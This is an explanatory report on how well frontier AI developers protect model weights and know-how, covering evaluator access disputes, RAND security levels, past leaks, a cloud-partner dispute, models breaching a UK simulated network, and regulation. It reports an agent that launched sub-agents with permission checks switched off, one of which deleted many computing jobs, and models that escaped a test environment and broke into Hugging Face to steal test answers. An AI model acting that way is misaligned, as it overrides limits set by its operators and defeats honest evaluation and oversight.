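The evaluators and their supporters have mostly asked for information other than the weights. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

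*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side has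 publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge who is right about the details. Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Even with its broader access at Anthropic, METR couldn't publish all the evidence it saw. In November it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Because the redactions protect know-how, they would still be a problem for outside evaluation even if nobody needed access to the weights.

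### Know-how that no server can hold

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights" and explain why it is valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of methods would need only an eighth of the computing power for the same performance.

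A company can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code on researchers' computers, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's study lists 44 ways to obtain these insights. The experts it consulted considered routes through people highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the weakest. An employee may accidentally give away a valuable method in a conference talk.

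Moving researchers to an interface protects only some of the company's know-how. It can hide the architecture from people who would otherwise see it in their scripts, and it keeps the weights away from anyone who might study them for clues to how the company made them. But Redwood believes changes in architecture account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer was invented. An interface like Tinker also puts the training algorithm on the researcher's own computer. This helps protect the weights, but it leaves a valuable part of the company's know-how on a machine that is hard to guard.

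RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their work requires. This conflicts with what evaluators want, because they can't specify in advance which conversations or files will reveal problems the company has missed. The company's own researchers also find it harder to learn from one another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, to match RAND's five for weights. The first two consist mostly of good security habits, and the third adds programmes against disloyal insiders and formal classification of information. The top two could require isolated, shielded workplaces, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures would be possible only with a government's help. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights. For example, it might protect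 its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

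## How well are the leading companies' weights protected today?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. According to the Greek news site Protothema, the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Press accounts of the report don't name the assessors, and Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not confirm it. The sourcing is thin, but the ratings are more specific than companies' usual descriptions of their security.

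A company at SL3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee, but probably not the intelligence agency of a leading state. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A company just below SL3 lacks some of the level's protections, and a criminal group may find the gap. Several newspapers were therefore slightly generous in taking the rating to mean that both companies are safe from ordinary criminals.

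Neither company disputed the rating in the replies newspapers published. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending the most powerful models against states was a matter of national security and required more investment and cooperation with the government. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

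### What the companies are aiming for

In its August risk report, as summarised by rud.is, Anthropic again did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic listed ten controls but blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying the six, so readers can see that it limits outgoing data, for example, but not whether the limit has exceptions.

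In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. It had decided that Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, was a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, and that its existing access controls were no longer adequate for its own AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that contain weights, and that the computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. An intruder on a cluster therefore has to find a permitted connection before trying to send data out.

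The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that by 2025 the company was keeping internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection, using biometric checks, and letting employees see only projects they were cleared for. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. It said it had increased testing of its security controls to suit a model with such abilities.

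Other developers have published targets, but no comparable ratings have come out. In September 2025, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI's August 2025 framework aimed to protect its models from motivated thieves without state backing. Meta committed itself only loosely in February 2025, promising to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

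The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the companies on their safety practices as a whole. It gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Because the grades cover more than weight security, Anthropic's top grade is compatible with a security rating of SL3 or lower.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends that the industry reach a higher level of security, roughly SL4, once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. It recommends the same for models that can replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons.

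Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to build stronger protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on how to stop the best-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to have that level of security in place before the models arrive.

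### The weights that got out

The best-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, began with copies that the developers had given to others. LLaMA's weights leaked online about a week after Meta announced the model. Miqu was a compressed version of an older model, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the leak.

NovelAI, a smaller company, sold access to an image generator but kept the model files private. In October 2022, an intruder got into its code repositories, and the files soon appeared on file-sharing networks.

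As of December 2026, no theft of weights from a closed frontier service is publicly known. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

This is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state running a stolen model would want to keep it secret. Companies don't always announce break-ins either. In early 2023, an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

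A company may also fail to notice a theft. rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs.

Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. An agent that only copied files would have left no such obvious sign, although Anthropic's limits on outgoing data might still have stopped the copy from leaving its systems. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

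Another incident in April 2026 shows that people can gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key for several Anthropic models. One of these was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its hacking skills. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and could shut the contractors out completely because they had no access to the weights.

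### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic has promised to stop corporate spies from stealing its model weights. Amazon and Google already ran Claude in their data centres when Microsoft joined them in November 2025. That month, an outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy, because all three companies also compete with it.

The critic imagined a senior executive at one of these companies ordering a theft. The company's own espionage team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and would then have unlimited physical access to a server with readable weights in its memory. The critic thought a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had helped write a design paper on the hardware protections a host would need, and the critic believed most of them were not yet standard in data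 centres.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. The officer declined to discuss particular partners. Another employee pointed out that in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the policy. It defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The employee counted people at partner companies among them.

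The critic objected that almost everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the broader definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the promise, compared with the 50 to 100 a reader might expect.

The employee then narrowed the exclusion to people with authorised access to the weights, and said that most of them worked at Anthropic. The promise still covered staff at a partner who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against these staff, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

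That clarification answers part of the complaint but makes the technical question more important, since Anthropic has to be able to stop people who work in the building where its weights run. Defenders of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives operators no way to log in to customers' machines. This protects well against a dishonest administrator, but less well against a team that can open the server. The physical attacks of autumn 2025 defeated Intel and AMD enclaves with cheap equipment, though they did not target Nitro.

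The critic's case is weaker on motive. A theft would be a serious crime, and getting caught could badly damage a company that depends on customers trusting it with their data. The critic estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams in general and had not excluded those that seemed unlikely to attack.

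The August 2026 risk report still includes corporate espionage in the promise and leaves out sophisticated insiders, so the definition still matters. In that report, Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to defend as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A thief needs only one copy and would look for it at the provider with the weakest security.

### What a break-in costs now

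AI is changing what an attacker can achieve with the people, time and money that RAND's levels assume. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network without human help.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, called Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has separate corporate, management and research sections. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and planted no flaws for the models to find. The models could connect to the network but had no passwords. They had to gain control of the Windows machines in the research section by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password.

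| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models had to do original security research. They formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. The fastest run cost about $50. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

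The conditions favoured the models, however. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's explanation of a setup error that let the models reach internal systems directly. The models therefore skipped the first stage of a real break-in.

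The models were also trying to steal only a Windows password hash, which is 16 bytes long, while someone stealing a frontier model has to move a terabyte out of the company's systems. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could move that much data despite an egress limit.

Even so, the prices matter for RAND's scale, whose SL2 attacker is a lone hacker with up to $10,000. That would pay for about 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the hacker could get a similar model without safeguards, they could attempt work that would otherwise need a team of specialists. A developer that meets SL3 against the human attackers RAND described in 2024 may then face much more capable attackers with the same budget.

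The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. This makes it more important for a company guarding weights to have someone watching the alarms at all hours.

Developers also have to guard against their own models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI models being tested with their guardrails removed escaped from a closed environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic now lists its own models hacking their way out of its systems among the risks its security has to cover. Unlike an outside attacker, such a model starts inside the company's network.

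Attackers may also become more interested in stealing the weights. In its August report, Anthropic reasoned that tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to obtain a model's abilities through the API, so theft becomes comparatively more attractive.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code's measures include encrypting unreleased weights, recording every place they are stored, limiting how many people can access them directly, and having outsiders review the defences.

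The code does not set a RAND level, so a company can comply without claiming to stop a state's best hackers. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act itself binds all five companies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

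California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but lets them choose the level of protection. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. Signatories of the European code must report serious security breaches to the EU's AI Office within days, but don't have to tell the public. A successful theft could therefore remain secret even if the developer noticed it and obeyed the law.

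The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. Under a September 2026 accord with President Trump, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord's effect on weight security will depend largely on whether those standards cover weights and how well-equipped an attacker the controls must be designed to stop.

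Anne Neuberger led intelligence operations at the NSA and later served as deputy national security adviser. Gupta quotes her as saying that the companies could do a lot more and should "frankly be required" to do so. A requirement would also address Anthropic's objection to acting alone, at least among the companies it covered.

### What SL5 would take

RAND (2024) found that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, although it judged all of them feasible within a year. More than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or below SL3. This suggests that a lack of technology isn't the only obstacle.

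SL5 is a much larger step because the attacker may spend a thousand times as much on one operation as an SL3 attacker. RAND and the draft SL5 standard call for more layers of defence, tamper-resistant enclaves and an isolated network. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would also have to control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive systems.

Companies would need government help for some of this. They can't judge alone what a foreign intelligence agency can do, because much of the evidence is secret. Rosen therefore wants the US government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise.

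*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a minimum standard that would stop at least the attackers RAND assigns to SL4, with technical and financial support from the government. The standard would explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise, a company could protect its public models well while protecting a stronger unreleased one less. OpenAI already accepts in its safety framework that internal models may need more protection than the ones it sells, which the paper describes as an exception among frontier developers.

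Improving security slows development. During its hardening effort in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The company later postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and according to the Financial Times, it still had not clearly passed SL3.

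Moving to SL5 would slow the remaining work too. Researchers on an isolated network can't download new software tools, so someone has to inspect each one and carry it in. A tight limit on outgoing data could also confine each training run to a single site. These delays would last as long as the isolation.

Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. At that point, competitors would have the most to gain from its weights, and stopping to protect them would set Anthropic back the most.

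Some people doubt that better security at a single company would be good for the world. The critic in the cloud dispute was undecided. A company that expects rivals to steal its next model has less reason to spend $100 billion on training it, and other governments could examine a stolen model for threats that its developer had kept secret. But the critic called theft a terrible substitute for proper inspections, and a thief would not be bound by the developer's safeguards.

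A developer could limit the cost of SL5 by moving only its most capable unreleased models to an isolated network, as described in the draft standard. But once it sells access to one of these models, that model stays protected at SL5 only if every data centre serving it also meets SL5.
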